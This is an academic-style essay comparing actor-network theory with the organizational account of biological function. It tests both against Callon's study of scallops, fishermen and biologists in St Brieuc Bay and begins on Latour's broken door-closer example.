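# Actor-network theory and organizational closure: two accounts of what acts and what has a function of its own

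## The two theories and the question between them

Actor-network theory is an approach in sociology that Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed from the early 1980s. Its practitioners describe people, animals, machines and texts in one vocabulary, and attribute an action to a whole network of them. In the philosophy of biology, defenders of the organizational account of function hold that a part has a function of its own only if it belongs to a system that produces and maintains itself, as a living body does. The two theories address different problems, but both bear on the question of whether a machine can have a function in its own right or only the function that people give it.

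A water pump and a heart both push liquid along by means of chambers and valves, and both wear out. When a seal in the pump fails, somebody has to replace it. When proteins in the heart muscle break down, the body's cells make replacements, and they can do so only because the heart keeps them supplied with oxygen and nutrients. People say that the pump is for raising water and that the heart is for pumping blood, but the statement about the pump seems to be true because of what builders, owners and users want, while nobody's wishes seem to settle what a heart is for. If a village decided to keep a dry pump as a monument, the pump would then be for something else, and nothing about its physical makeup would make that decision mistaken.

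A thing's function is *ascribed* if it has that function because designers, users or owners want something from it. A part's function is *intrinsic* if it comes from what the part does for the system that maintains it, regardless of what any user or observer wants. The heart is the standard candidate for an intrinsic function. The pump is a human-maintained machine, meaning that people make, repair and replace its parts, and its function looks ascribed. An actor-network sociologist would describe the seal, the mechanic, the heart and the cardiologist in the same terms, and might never distinguish intrinsic from ascribed functions. Whether such a description dissolves the question about machines or just leaves it unanswered depends on what each theory commits its proponents to.

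### Actor-network theory

Latour (1997), in *On actor-network theory*, traces the approach to a Paris group in science and technology studies that began the work at the start of the 1980s. It started as a complaint about how sociologists of science explained scientific disputes. These sociologists were impartial about nature, in that they described the winners and losers of a dispute in the same terms and did not explain a victory by saying that the winner was right. Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, pointed out that they dropped this impartiality when they turned to society, and treated class interests or professional norms as settled facts that explained why the dispute ended as it did. But sociologists argue about classes and norms as endlessly as physicists argue about neutrinos, and the scientists under study also disagree about society, so these explanations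 relied on a sociology that was no more certain than the science.

Callon proposed three principles for the observer and applied them in a study of scallops, fishermen and marine biologists in the Bay of Saint-Brieuc.

- *Agnosticism.* The observer takes no side in the technical arguments, and takes none when the people in the story describe themselves or their society either. If they are still disputing who somebody is, the observer leaves it open.
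- *Generalized symmetry.* One vocabulary has to serve for the natural, technical and social parts of the story. The observer may choose the vocabulary but may not change it on passing from the technical to the social.
- *Free association.* The observer gives up any prior division between natural and social events, and follows the actors to see how they connect and separate things.

Suppose a pump stands idle because its rod has snapped and the committee that should pay for a new rod has stopped meeting. An ordinary report would give a mechanical cause and then a social one. Under generalized symmetry, the observer treats both the rod and the committee as links that no longer hold, and asks what made them hold before. Callon uses the vocabulary of *translation*, the process by which some actors define the roles and wants of others, tie them together and come to speak for them. He grants that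 an account in these terms is no more valid than one in other terms.

The word for the participants, *actant*, came from semiotics, the study of how signs and stories carry meaning. The semiotician Algirdas Julien Greimas used it for whatever fills a role in a story, regardless of what kind of thing it is. In a fairy tale, the rescuer can be a wand, a dwarf or a passing thought. Latour adopted the term because "actor" suggests a human being with intentions, and in the 1997 paper an actant is anything that others credit as the source of an action. In *Reassembling the social*, Latour (2005) gives a stricter test. The thing must make a difference to the course of some other agent's action, and there must be a trial by which someone could detect the difference. A hammer passes because driving a nail with one is a different activity from driving it without one, but a hidden force that leaves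 no trace fails. A rain god is an actant under the 1997 definition as soon as farmers credit it with rain, while the 2005 test requires somebody to show what the god changed. From here on, this report uses *actant* in the later sense, for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to a course of action.

Passing the test does not make the hammer the cause of the nail going in. The 2005 book describes a range of weaker relations between determining an act and being mere background to it. A thing may permit an action, encourage it, suggest it or get in its way. The book also separates *intermediaries*, which pass on a cause unchanged so that the input predicts the output, from *mediators*, which alter what passes through them. This distinction also applies to delegation, which means giving a thing a task that a person would otherwise have to do. A spring that closes a door in place of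 a porter may do exactly the porter's job, or may change it somewhat.

A network in this sense consists of the ties among actants, of whatever kind, through which something gets done. Law (1992) argues in *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network* that without his computer, colleagues, office and books, he would not be a sociologist who writes papers and gives lectures. He concludes that an agent never consists of a body alone, and that every actor is also a network. This is a version of *distributed agency*, the view that an action belongs to a chain or network of actants and not to one source inside it. Law also describes a machine as a set of roles that technical parts play together with operators, users and repairers. On this description, the person who fits a pump's new seal is as much a part of the working pump as the seal is.

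### A rule of method or a claim about the world

Later disputes about actor-network theory often concern whether its principles are instructions for writing descriptions or statements about what exists. Its founders have said things that support both readings.

Callon calls his principles methodological, and they are rules for the observer. Read this way, generalized symmetry implies nothing about what scallops or pumps are. A historian can describe a battle and a harvest in one vocabulary without supposing that they are the same sort of thing. Free association goes a little further, because it requires the observer to reject the hypothesis of a definite boundary between the natural and the social, and to treat any such division as a result of analysis. Rejecting that hypothesis, rather than just setting it aside, begins to sound like a claim about the world.

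Law denies that people and things differ in kind, but he calls this "an analytical stance, not an ethical position" and adds that nobody need treat friends as machines. This separates the stance from ethics but leaves open whether it is also true. Soon after, he writes that people are who they are because they are patterned networks of materials, which is surely a claim about people.

The 1997 paper contains both readings. Latour describes the theory there as a fusion of a semiotic definition of how entities are built, a method for recording the building, and an ontological claim (a claim about what there is) that actants themselves have the character of networks. He calls the theory as much a metaphysics as a sociology, and writes that there is literally nothing but networks. Yet he also compares it to cartography, which is not a theory of the shape of coastlines. He explains that he calls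 actors infinitely pliable because the observer has to assume this in order to record every actor, and that it doesn't describe any real actor. By 2005 he leans toward treating the theory as a method. In a dialogue between a professor and a student in *Reassembling the social*, the professor likens the theory to a pencil or a brush rather than to any shape drawn with it, though he adds that tools always modify the goals of their users.

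If generalized symmetry is a rule of method, it is compatible with the claim that the heart has an intrinsic function and the pump has none. The rule forbids the observer to assume that difference at the start, but the observer may still find it by the end. If generalized symmetry is instead the claim that there are only networks, with no difference in kind among the things in them, it contradicts the organizational account. That claim needs its own argument, because the usefulness of network descriptions would not establish it. Callon's principles better support the methodological reading, but Latour makes the ontological claim too plainly for it to be read as only a rule of method.

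At the end of the 1997 paper, Latour concedes that actor-network theory is "an extremely bad tool" for telling one kind of association from another. He writes that its pictures lack colour and contrast, and that different types of connection still have to be specified. This bears directly on the question, because any difference that matters between a body repairing its heart and a mechanic repairing a pump is a difference between types of connection.

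### The organizational account of function

Philosophers of biology want a theory of function to account for both purpose and norms. Saying that the heart's function is to pump blood seems to help explain why there are hearts, so functions involve a purpose. It also sets a *norm*, a standard by which a part or a system works or fails. By this standard, a heart fails if it pumps weakly but not if it beats too softly to hear.

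Two older families of theory each provide part of this. On selected-effect theories, a trait's function is whatever earlier instances of the trait did that led natural selection to favour it. This explains why hearts exist and what they ought to do, but it makes a function a fact about ancestors and leaves out what the heart contributes now. On systemic theories, a function is a part's present contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it. This captures what the part does now, but it counts too many things as functions, since nearly anything contributes to some capacity that an observer might find interesting.

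Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, tried to derive both purpose and norm from a system's present organization. They begin with nonliving things, such as a candle flame, that maintain themselves. Combustion produces the flame, and the flame keeps the temperature high enough for combustion to continue, vaporizes more wax, and creates an air current that draws in oxygen and carries off waste gases. These effects partly explain why combustion continues at the end of the wick, and Mossio and colleagues see a rudimentary purpose in this. They also see a rudimentary norm, since the flame has to behave this way or go out.

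Nobody assigns functions to the parts of a flame, however, and the organizational account explains why. A flame contains many kinds of molecule, but they all contribute to a single pattern, and it is the pattern as a whole that maintains the flame. One cannot pick out a structure that the flame has made and say what it contributes that another does not. The flame lacks *organizational differentiation*, the condition in which a self-maintaining system produces distinct parts that contribute to its upkeep in different ways. This distinction may be less clear than it looks, because a flame heats, vaporizes and ventilates, and those could count as three contributions. The argument requires them to be three effects of one structure, so it depends heavily on what counts as a distinct structure.

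A living cell clearly has such structures. Its membrane keeps the substances inside at the concentrations that the cell's reactions need. Its DNA is a template for proteins, which decay fast enough that the cell must keep making them. Many of those proteins are enzymes, which regulate the cell's reactions, including those that lead to new enzymes. The cell makes all these parts, each does something different for it, and it has to go on making them to stay alive.

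From the contrast between flame and cell Mossio and colleagues draw a definition. A type of trait T has a function in a system S, whose organization is O, if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. T contributes to the maintenance of O.
2. O exerts constraints under which the system produces and maintains T.
3. S is organizationally differentiated.

The heart meets these conditions. It pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the cells, removes their waste, and stabilizes the body's temperature and acidity. The body in turn grows and repairs the heart. It also produces many other organs that help maintain the body in other ways.

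The purpose comes from the first two conditions together. A body has a heart because the heart pumps blood, and without circulation the body would soon die, and the heart with it. An effect can thus explain why the thing that produces it exists, without a designer or foresight, because the thing lasts only as long as the effect does. The norm comes from the same circular dependence. A self-maintaining system has to run in certain ways or cease to exist, and Mossio and colleagues take those conditions of existence, which an observer can discover but does not choose, as the standard for its activity.

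Some things fail only one of the conditions for being a functional part. Oxygen, food and gravity help to maintain a body that does not produce them, and Mossio and colleagues call such things useful but not functional. The village pump seems to be useful in this sense to the people who drink from it, since their bodies do not produce it. The pump example applies the definition to an artefact, whereas the paper leaves artefacts for later work, though it predicts that one account will cover both organisms and artefacts.

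A part is dysfunctional if the body makes and maintains it but it fails to contribute as it should. But if a part must contribute to have a function, then a heart that stops contributing should lose its function, and it could no longer be failing to perform it. Mossio and colleagues avoid this problem by defining functions for types of trait in classes of system. Each class has one or more *regimes of self-maintenance*, which are ways a member can be organized and survive as a member of the class. All human regimes require the pumping of blood, but some do not require sight, and a person whose eyes fail has to shift to another way of finding food and getting about. The failing eye is dysfunctional relative to the regime that relies on sight.

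This answer is workable but has a drawback. The standard for one person's heart now depends partly on how other members of the class maintain themselves, and the paper grants that how systems are sorted into classes and regimes depends on context. The norm is still independent of what anyone wants from the heart, but it is not quite a fact about a single body alone. The account also differs from selected-effect theories over traits that no longer do what selection once favoured. A selected-effect theorist says that such a trait still has its function, while the organizational account says that it had the function but has lost it.

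### Constraints, dependence and organizational closure

Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that a circular process has a purpose of its own only if the system constrains itself through a network of constraints that depend on one another. The water cycle is circular, but few people would say that rain is for filling rivers. Montévil and Mossio (2015) define the terms in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*.

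They start by separating processes, in which things change or get used up, from constraints. A *constraint* is a structure that channels a process while staying unchanged over the time the process takes, as a pipe channels water. In symbols, let A → B be a process in which A becomes B, and let A_C → B_C be the same process under the influence of C. Then C is a constraint on A → B at the time scale τ if and only if:

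- at τ, the two processes differ as far as B is concerned, so that C makes a difference to the outcome;
- at τ, the process A_C → B_C leaves unchanged those aspects of C that make the difference.

Blood vessels are a constraint on the movement of oxygen. They bring it close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse, and their shape is the same after the oxygen has passed through as before. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. It changes briefly when it binds to the molecules it works on, but returns to its initial state by the end of the reaction. Over much longer times enzymes decay and vessels grow, so a thing is a constraint only with respect to a particular process and time scale.

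By this definition, the heart and the pump are both constraints. The heart's architecture (the shape of the chambers, the contracting fibres and the tissue that conducts the electrical signal) directs the release of energy and is not used up by the beat. Montévil and Mossio point out that the energy itself comes from chemical stores in the muscle cells, which the beat does use up, so the heart is not disqualified for giving energy to the blood. The barrel and valves of a hand pump direct the energy of somebody's arm in much the same way, and are not used up by the stroke.

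The requirement that a constraint make a difference is very close to Latour's test for an actor, since both compare the course of events with the thing and without it. Every constraint would therefore seem to be an actant, though many actants, such as fuel, are not constraints, because the process consumes them. The theories differ in how they treat stability. For Montévil and Mossio, a thing is a constraint because it stays the same while acting. In the 1997 paper, Latour takes it as the rule that whatever moves through a network changes and is changed, so a thing that stays stable is an exception that needs explaining.

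Constraints eventually wear out and have to be renewed. Let C₁ be a constraint on A₁ → B₁ at time scale τ₁. C₁ *depends* on C₂ if, at time scale τ₂, C₂ constrains a process A₂ → C₁ that produces the aspects of C₁ that let it constrain A₁ → B₁. For example, an enzyme is a constraint at the time scale of the reaction it speeds up, but a product at the time scale of protein synthesis. At that scale, the constraints are the ribosomes, which assemble the enzyme, and the messenger RNA, which specifies its sequence, so the enzyme depends on both. The dependence is *direct* if no other process that maintains the relevant aspect of C₁ at τ₂ comes after the one C₂ constrains. The number of copies of an enzyme that a cell makes depends directly on messenger RNA, but the enzyme's folded shape depends on it only indirectly, because other proteins later affect the folding.

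*Organizational closure* is then a property of a set of constraints. The set has it if every constraint Cᵢ in the set meets the first two conditions below and the set as a whole meets the third:

1. Cᵢ depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set.
2. At least one other constraint in the set depends on Cᵢ.
3. The set does not split into two sets that each meet the first two conditions.

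In a set of constraints with organizational closure, each constraint depends on at least one other in the set and helps maintain at least one other in the set, and together they form a single system. Montévil and Mossio illustrate this with five constraints. C₂, C₃ and C₄ form a loop, so they have organizational closure. C₁ depends on another constraint but none depends on it, and C₅ helps produce another constraint but depends on none of them, so both belong to the environment.

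Unless all the time scales in such a loop are equal, some constraints act faster than the system makes them and others act more slowly. In a simple ring where C₂ depends on C₃, C₃ on C₄, and C₄ on C₂, the differences between the scale at which each constraint acts and the scale of the process that produces it are τ₂ − τ₃, τ₃ − τ₄ and τ₄ − τ₂. These add up to zero, so if they are not all zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative. Alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that constrains the mineralization of bone, is one of the slow constraints, since bone takes longer to mineralize than the enzyme takes to make. A snapshot of a body therefore could not reveal organizational closure. Montévil and Mossio think an observer of an adult mammal has to take in time scales from fractions of a second to a substantial part of a lifetime.

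Under these definitions, a function is the action of a constraint that belongs to such a set. In 2009, Mossio and colleagues had used "organizational closure" more loosely, for any circular relation between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale processes that generate it. In that sense, a candle flame has organizational closure and lacks only differentiation. The 2015 definition requires every constraint to depend on *another* constraint, so a flame with only one constraining pattern cannot have closure, and differentiation no longer needs a separate clause. Later sections use the 2015 sense.

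The weakest point in the definition is probably the requirement that dependence be direct. Montévil and Mossio say that they offer no theoretical justification for it in the paper. They include it to keep loose cooperation from counting as a single organism-like system. If some members of a group hunt and others cook, everyone depends on the hunters, but presumably only indirectly, since other processes come between the kill and the maintenance of anyone's body. Without this requirement, a great many helpful arrangements would meet the definition. This is the basis of an objection, important for the village pump, that organizational closure is too easy to satisfy.

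### Two kinds of boundary

An earlier theory of living systems, *autopoiesis*, or self-making, put the boundary in physical space. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced it in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, which sustain the network and separate it from its surroundings. In a cell, the model case, metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism from dispersing. A system that doesn't make such a border for itself is not autopoietic. Montévil and Mossio count autopoiesis among the predecessors of their own theory, but find it too vague about which constituents close the loop and how the loop relates to the matter and energy flowing through it.

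They draw their own boundary by membership. Constraints in the loop make up the system, and all other constraints belong to the environment. By this test, a cell's membrane is part of the cell because it depends on other constraints and they depend on it, not because it surrounds them. In a cell the two boundaries more or less coincide, but they can differ elsewhere. The grit in a hen's gizzard lies inside the bird and helps to grind its food, but the hen does not produce it, so it falls outside the loop. The definition also allows a structure that an animal builds and maintains outside its skin to be part of the loop.

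Membership is a yes-or-no matter in principle, but nobody has a complete list of the constraints in any organism. Montévil and Mossio therefore recommend ascribing organizational closure only to the largest mutually dependent set in the description available. The heart and the lungs depend on each other, but the pair does not count as a system, because a larger set contains it. This rule causes a problem when two organisms depend directly on each other, as in some symbioses, because the largest set then includes both and neither organism would count as a system on its own.

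As a remedy, Montévil and Mossio propose counting dependencies by location. Let K(V) be the number of dependencies of the whole set that fall within a volume V. If V starts inside one of two symbiotic cells and grows, K rises fast while V is taking in that cell, levels off once V has passed the membrane, and rises again when V reaches the other cell. The sharp drop in K's rate of increase marks the first cell's border. The procedure measures a tendency toward organizational closure, which comes in degrees. Montévil and Mossio expect it to be weaker in a biofilm, a mat of many bacteria, than in a single bacterium. The procedure is sensible, though they call it preliminary. However, it reintroduces physical space to distinguish individual organisms that the loop alone had merged.

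Mossio and colleagues had already introduced larger loops in their 2009 paper to account for reproductive organs, which do nothing to keep alive the body that has them. They locate the function of these organs in a wider system, either a lineage of successive generations or an ecosystem, and admit that a theory of such systems had still to be worked out. The system's boundary can therefore be moved far outward, and the list of functions extended with it, before anyone has given a reason to stop.

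### Three questions for every case

The eight cases that follow range from scallop larvae to groups of AI agents. In each, this report compares how the two theories explain what acts, where the boundary lies, and what makes something a malfunction.

Actor-network theory gives the readier answer to the question of what acts. The observer follows the chain and includes every actant that makes a detectable difference, so the arm, the handle, the seal, the mechanic and the shop that sold the seal may all have a share in raising water. The organizational account is not a theory of action, and its defenders regard a single constraint as only one more cause. The closest they come to an actor is the whole set of constraints whose joint activity keeps the set going.

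The theories disagree most about boundaries. Latour writes that a network is "all boundary without inside and outside", and the only question one can ask about any two elements is whether they are connected. An observer may have a practical reason to stop following connections at the village limits, but nothing in the network requires it. In the organizational account, the loop, if there is one, determines the boundary, so an observer can get the boundary wrong.

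Law observes that a television is a single object to its owner until it breaks down, when it turns into a tangle of components and repairers, and that illness does the same to a body. Breakdown in this sense makes a network visible. An actor-network study can record in detail who calls a thing broken and what they do about it, but the theory has no standard by which everyone involved could be mistaken. The organizational account has such a standard for hearts, under which a heart can be failing even if the patient feels perfectly well. If a whole village were content with a dry pump, an actor-network description would report no breakdown, and an organizational theorist could find one only if the pump belonged to some larger self-maintaining system.

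## Scallops, fishermen and biologists in St Brieuc Bay

Callon applied his three principles to a dispute about the increasingly scarce scallops of northern Brittany. He dates the decline at Brest to the 1970s and attributes it to starfish, a run of hard winters, and fishermen who dredged all year. At St Brieuc, further along the coast, the stock fell more slowly because there were fewer predators and the boats stayed in port for half the year. The scallops there have no coral (roe) during those months, and customers preferred scallops with coral.

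In 1972, scientists and fishermen's representatives met at Brest to discuss scallop farming. Three researchers from CNEXO, a public body for marine research, reported on a method used in Japan. Growers there hang collectors in the sea, where scallop larvae attach themselves and grow out of reach of predators. The growers then sow the young on the seabed and harvest them two or three years later. Production in Mutsu Bay rose from 430 tonnes in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1972, according to the French team's first published results (Buestel, Dao and Muller-Feuga, *Résultats préliminaires de l'expérience de collecte de naissain de coquille Saint-Jacques*). But the Japanese species is *Patinopecten yessoensis*, while the one at St Brieuc is *Pecten maximus*, and the researchers did not know whether its larvae would anchor to a collector.

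Callon followed what the three did with this question, using their reports, accounts of meetings and about twenty interviews. He divides the story into four "moments" of translation, which overlap in practice.

### The four moments of translation

In *problematization*, some actors make themselves indispensable to others. The researchers did this in reports and articles that defined three other parties and what each wanted. The fishermen would dredge the last scallop if left alone, but had a long-term interest in restocking the bay. Scientific colleagues knew nothing about these scallops and wanted to know more. The scallops wanted to survive. None of them could get what they wanted without an answer to the question of whether *Pecten maximus* anchors. This made the research programme what Callon calls an *obligatory passage point*, which the others have to go through to reach their own goals.

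*Interessement* comes from the Latin for being in between. A interests B by putting a device between B and everyone else who might have a claim on B. For the larvae, the device was a towline carrying a series of collectors, which were fine-meshed bags containing material the larvae could attach to. Larvae could drift in, but once they had grown into young scallops they could not get out. The bags protected them from starfish, from being carried away by currents, and from the dredge. For the fishermen's representatives, the devices were meetings and graphs of the shrinking stock, and for colleagues they were talks and publications.

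If these devices succeed, the result is *enrolment*, in which the others accept the roles laid out for them. Callon describes it as a negotiation, and the longest was with the larvae. The team laid six towlines in the bay, and four worked properly at first. Larvae anchored better where the tidal currents were weak and within five metres of the bottom. They grew more slowly on straw, broom or horsehair, which packed down and kept water from circulating. Colleagues agreed on the condition that earlier work was credited. In the discussion printed with the team's paper, a biologist named Lucas pointed out that others had already published the finding that young scallops attach themselves by a *byssus*, a bundle of threads. Another participant said nobody had known how long they stayed attached, whether five days or fifty. The fishermen's representatives agreed to everything without discussion.

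The English text of Callon's study also lists "parasites" among the enemies of the project. The French paper he is quoting has *levées parasites*, meaning unwanted haulings-up of the lines, and the "visitors" who displaced lines and tangled collectors were presumably people in boats. Generalized symmetry makes this slip easy to miss, though it did not cause it, because it hardly matters which force moved the lines in an account where currents, starfish and intruders all count as forces opposed to an alliance.

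In *mobilization*, the few who have accepted a role come to represent the many who have not been asked. The researchers counted the anchored larvae, turned the counts into tables and curves, and presented these in a lecture room at Brest, speaking for all the scallops in the bay. Callon sees a perfect symmetry between this and an election in which fishermen's ballots are counted and a delegate then speaks for people who are not in the room.

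Callon dates this meeting to November 1974 and writes that about a hundred larvae were enough to convince the audience. The discussion he quotes took place at a colloquium in October 1973, where Buestel and colleagues reported collecting more than 500 young scallops at St Brieuc. They estimated about 40 scallops for a well-placed collector, compared with 200 in the first year of the Japanese trials and 10,000 five years later. The sample was still small, so Callon's observation that a handful of animals stood for an entire stock still holds.

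In Callon's account, both the scallops and the fishermen then deserted. When the researchers repeated the experiment in later years, the collectors stayed "hopelessly empty". The researchers had also put the first season's young scallops on the bottom of the bay, inside a protective concrete belt. One Christmas Eve, within two years of the first anchorages, a crowd of fishermen went in and took them. Callon calls both cases *dissidence*. In each, a few individuals had represented a large population that did not follow them. The laboratory's director and the project's funders began to have doubts.

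Callon's account of the fishermen's raid may well be right, but his claim that the larvae anchored only in the first season does not fit the researchers' published results. Buestel, Dao and Lemarié (1979), in *Collecte de naissain de pectinidés en Bretagne*, reported catches in 1975 of up to 370 scallops per collector, with an average of 280 at one station for lines left in the water through September. Some collectors caught nothing, and displaced or chafing lines spoiled the results from nearly half of the collectors. Buestel and Dao (1979), in *Aquaculture extensive de la coquille Saint-Jacques*, wrote that collection at St Brieuc was not yet reliable enough for farming. The catch was therefore erratic, and in some years it may have been close to nil.

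### The impulse that Callon leaves unexplained

When Callon sets out the researchers' argument, he writes that the scallops must cooperate if they want to survive, "no matter what mechanisms explain this impulse". In a note, he warns readers not to find anthropomorphism in such phrases. The reasons for the scallops' conduct, whether they lie in genes or a divine plan, "matter little", because only how the various actors define that conduct counts. He treats people the same way. The fishermen want to protect their long-term interests "whatever their reasons", and he doesn't ask what motivates the researchers' colleagues either.

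This is reasonable for Callon's purpose, because he wants to explain how three men gained the right to speak for a bay, and what people took scallops to be like matters to that explanation. He goes further by adding that scallops are deemed to attach themselves and "therefore act". By that reasoning, a larva acts because somebody has credited it with acting. The larva would also pass the stricter test for an actant, since the researchers moved and redesigned their lines according to where larvae turned up.

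An organizational account tries to explain the impulse that Callon sets aside. Its defenders would start with the young scallop's body, where a good candidate for a functional part is the byssus, the threads that attach the animal to a surface. The byssus is a constraint because it holds the scallop in place while water flows past, and the flow leaves it unchanged. The scallop also makes the byssus and can regrow it. In March 1973, the researchers dredged about fifty young scallops from the bay, some attached to bits of sediment, and most of them grew new threads in the laboratory. If staying attached helps to keep a scallop alive at that age, then the byssus helps to maintain the body that produces it, and holding on is its intrinsic function. After some months the scallop lets go and lives loose on the seabed, so the byssus has this function only while the scallop is young.

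On this analysis, the conditions of a scallop's survival set the standard for how its parts should work, so nobody has to suppose that the scallop wants anything. That standard applies to individual animals, whereas Callon's "scallops" are sometimes larvae on a rope and sometimes a species with a threatened future. Restocking the bay was a human aim, and the people who had it intended to harvest the surviving scallops. An organizational theorist could appeal to the whole lineage, as with reproductive organs, but the theory of such larger systems is unfinished. Without that theory, the alliance in the researchers' reports is between the fishermen and a stock, and no individual scallop benefits from the stock's recovery.

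### Larva, towline and starfish

A towline is also a constraint, because its bags keep larvae in and predators out and are unchanged afterwards. Their effect is measurable, since Buestel and colleagues doubled their catch in 1975 by using a finer outer mesh. But larvae don't weave or mend the bags, so for them the towline is useful, like food, but not functional. The researchers ascribe to it the function of collecting young scallops, and they also repair it. The requirement of direct dependence seems designed to exclude longer loops, such as one in which towlines lead to scallops, scallops to income, income to research funds, and funds to new towlines.

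The starfish is a self-maintaining system that feeds on the larvae. Callon gives it the same position as the tidal current, that of a third party that breaks the link between researchers and larvae. An organizational theorist would separate the two, because a starfish can fail at feeding and a current cannot fail at anything. Different standards can also apply to the same event, since a starfish that eats scallops harms them and the researchers' work while functioning normally itself. When researchers reared young scallops in the sea off Brest in 1983, they started with 1.5 million and ended with 250,000. *Prégrossissement du naissain de coquille Saint-Jacques Pecten maximus (L.)* (Buestel, Guenole and Mingant, 1985) lists starfish among the season's troubles, along with a boring worm and an episode in July when many animals died.

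Dissidence is the finding that changes most. In Callon's account, a larva that leaves the line has detached itself from the project and betrayed those that stayed. The 1973 paper describes young scallops that let go when someone handles the line or when collectors rub together, and notes that they can attach again further away. Letting go of a chafing rope may keep a scallop alive. If so, nothing in the animal malfunctioned, and only the collector failed, at a task people had given it. Conversely, a larva unable to make threads would be defective even if it was in the bag when the researchers counted. Callon's terms can't describe either case, because the only failure they cover is failure to keep to an assigned role.

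The organizational account does not explain why a collector came up empty. The likely explanations come from ordinary marine biology and include tides, mesh, handling and the timing of spawning. Buestel, Cochard and colleagues (1982) describe in *Production artificielle de naissain de coquilles Saint-Jacques Pecten maximus (L.)* how they raised larvae from wild parents in a hatchery. On the organizational account, the parts of these larvae keep their functions however much work the staff do, because each larva still builds its own body.

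Much of Callon's study is unaffected by this, including his account of how the researchers came to speak for everyone else and his claim that the project needed the fishermen as much as the larvae. Later events support that claim. After a programme from 1983 to 1987, Dao, Buestel and colleagues reported that their techniques could stabilize the catch at St Brieuc, but that the human context of the fisheries still prevented them from applying all the innovations.

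The ontological reading of the study does run into trouble. Callon writes that B's properties are consolidated or redefined during interessement, that B is a "result" of its tie to A, and that if mobilization succeeds, *Pecten maximus* "exists as a species which anchors itself". But the researchers found young scallops attached to sediment in March 1973, before the first towline went into St Brieuc Bay in July. Negotiation may have led people to generally accept that these scallops anchor, but it did not cause them to anchor.

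### Whose word to take about scallops

In *Epistemological chicken*, the sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley (1992) objected to the way Callon made larvae part of a sociological explanation. They were defending an older approach to the study of science, in which only people act. Pickering (1993), in *The Mangle of Practice*, restates their argument as a dilemma. An analyst can treat "the larvae anchored" as an account that scientists produced, and then study the scientists. Or the analyst can treat the larvae as agents in their own right, but then has to defer to the people with the instruments and training to say what larvae do. On this argument, whatever Callon says about scallops rests either on the biologists' word or on his own invention, and in neither case does his sociology add to what is known about scallops.

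Callon's text gives this objection some support. He quotes the researchers on the poor results with horsehair, but a page later writes that they enticed the larvae with horsehair in preference to nylon, which is the wrong way round. He also calls scallops crustaceans, though they are molluscs. These errors are small, but like the claim about the "only" anchorages, they show up when one checks what the biologists wrote. Callon does depend on the biologists' word, and he tends to be wrong where he departs from it.

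Collins and Yearley's dilemma proves less than they wanted, because it concerns who is entitled to describe a larva's behaviour, not whether larvae do anything. An analyst who defers to biologists already grants that there is behaviour to describe. Analysts can also depend on experts without accepting everything they say, since anyone who can read a table can compare Callon's account with the catch figures and see where they differ.

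Latour and Callon (1992) replied in the same volume with *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*. Their critics, they write, had accused them of bringing back naturalism and technical determinism, based on Callon's paper on scallops and one by Latour on door-closers. They rejected the choice between nature and society. According to Pickering, they drew that choice as a horizontal line and added a vertical axis for "shifting out agencies", the activity by which a text assigns actions to one character or another. In texts, an actant can start as a guess, become a real entity, and later turn out to be an artefact. An analyst can follow these changes of status without deciding in advance whether the actant belongs to nature or society.

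This is a good defence of Callon's vocabulary. The statement that *Pecten maximus* anchors did change status several times in his story, and he could record the changes without judging them. But he also writes that establishing the fact took the complicity of the scallops as much as that of the fishermen. The reply defends the rule of method but does not support this stronger claim, because a theory of how characters behave in texts gives no evidence about animals in the sea.

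Pickering, also a sociologist of science, makes a similar complaint. He was attracted to actor-network theory because it let instruments and substances *do* things, and he regards the appeal to semiotics as a retreat into talk about representations. He avoids the dilemma by paying attention to time. While research is going on, the scientist doesn't know what the material will do either, so the sociologist can follow the trials without deferring to anyone. His example is the physicist Donald Glaser, who built the first bubble chambers, detectors in which particles leave trails of bubbles in a liquid. Glaser tried to trigger the chamber with cosmic rays and got no tracks. After other triggers also failed, he worked out that the chamber expanded too slowly to catch the tracks before they vanished. Pickering calls such a block a *resistance*, the response to it an *accommodation*, and the back-and-forth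 between them the *mangle*.

The scallop work fits this pattern well. After trials in 1973 and 1974, the team gave up the Japanese floating line because of Brittany's tides and rough surface water, and moved the collectors toward the bottom. One can describe this without taking a view on what larvae want. But Pickering's solution works best while the outcome is open. Once the 1975 catch figures exist, the biologists know more than the sociologist, and a description that ignored the figures would be worse.

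Pickering also breaks with generalized symmetry on one point. He argues that humans and things both act but only humans have intentions, because people construct goals that refer to future states and try to bring those states about. He sees no reason to suppose that televisions or DNA molecules do this. He grants that human goals also change in the course of the work. Glaser, for example, wanted to rescue small-scale cosmic-ray physics from the factory-like accelerator laboratories, but took his chamber to an accelerator when the triggers failed. Pickering's brief argument amounts to saying that scientific practice makes no sense without the scientists' intentions, while leaving out the intentions of things loses nothing comparable. That seems sufficient for larvae. The argument also separates the two mutinies that Callon had put together. The fishermen acted against a plan that their representatives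 had accepted, whereas the larvae were never presented with a plan, so only the fishermen's raid could be a betrayal in the ordinary sense.

The organizational account, however, draws a different dividing line from intention. Pickering groups microbes with machine tools as things that perform without intending anything, and a scallop larva would presumably belong with them. An organizational theorist can agree that the larva intends nothing and still hold that its byssus can fail by a standard that no observer supplied, while the towline can fail only by the researchers' standard. An account that allows no asymmetry except intention counts both the larva and the towline simply as nonhuman agents, and so omits the difference between a thread that an animal makes for itself and a rope that somebody has to mend.

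## A broken door-closer and the question of machine function

A door-closer, like the researchers' towline in St Brieuc Bay, keeps working only if somebody repairs it. One of Latour's best-known examples is a door-closer that nobody had repaired. On a freezing day in February, he found a handwritten notice on the door of La Halle aux Cuirs, a building at La Villette in Paris where a group of historians of science worked. It read, "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". *Groom* was both a French trademark for an automatic door-closer and a word for a butler, so the notice described a mechanical fault as an industrial dispute.

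Latour first published the example in *Mixing Humans and Nonhumans Together* (1988), a paper he signed as Jim Johnson of the Columbus Ohio School of Mines. His website lists it as written "with Jim Johnson". He retold the story at greater length in *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), where he argues that moral rules and ties among people are too weak to account for social order, and that everyday devices supply much of what is missing.

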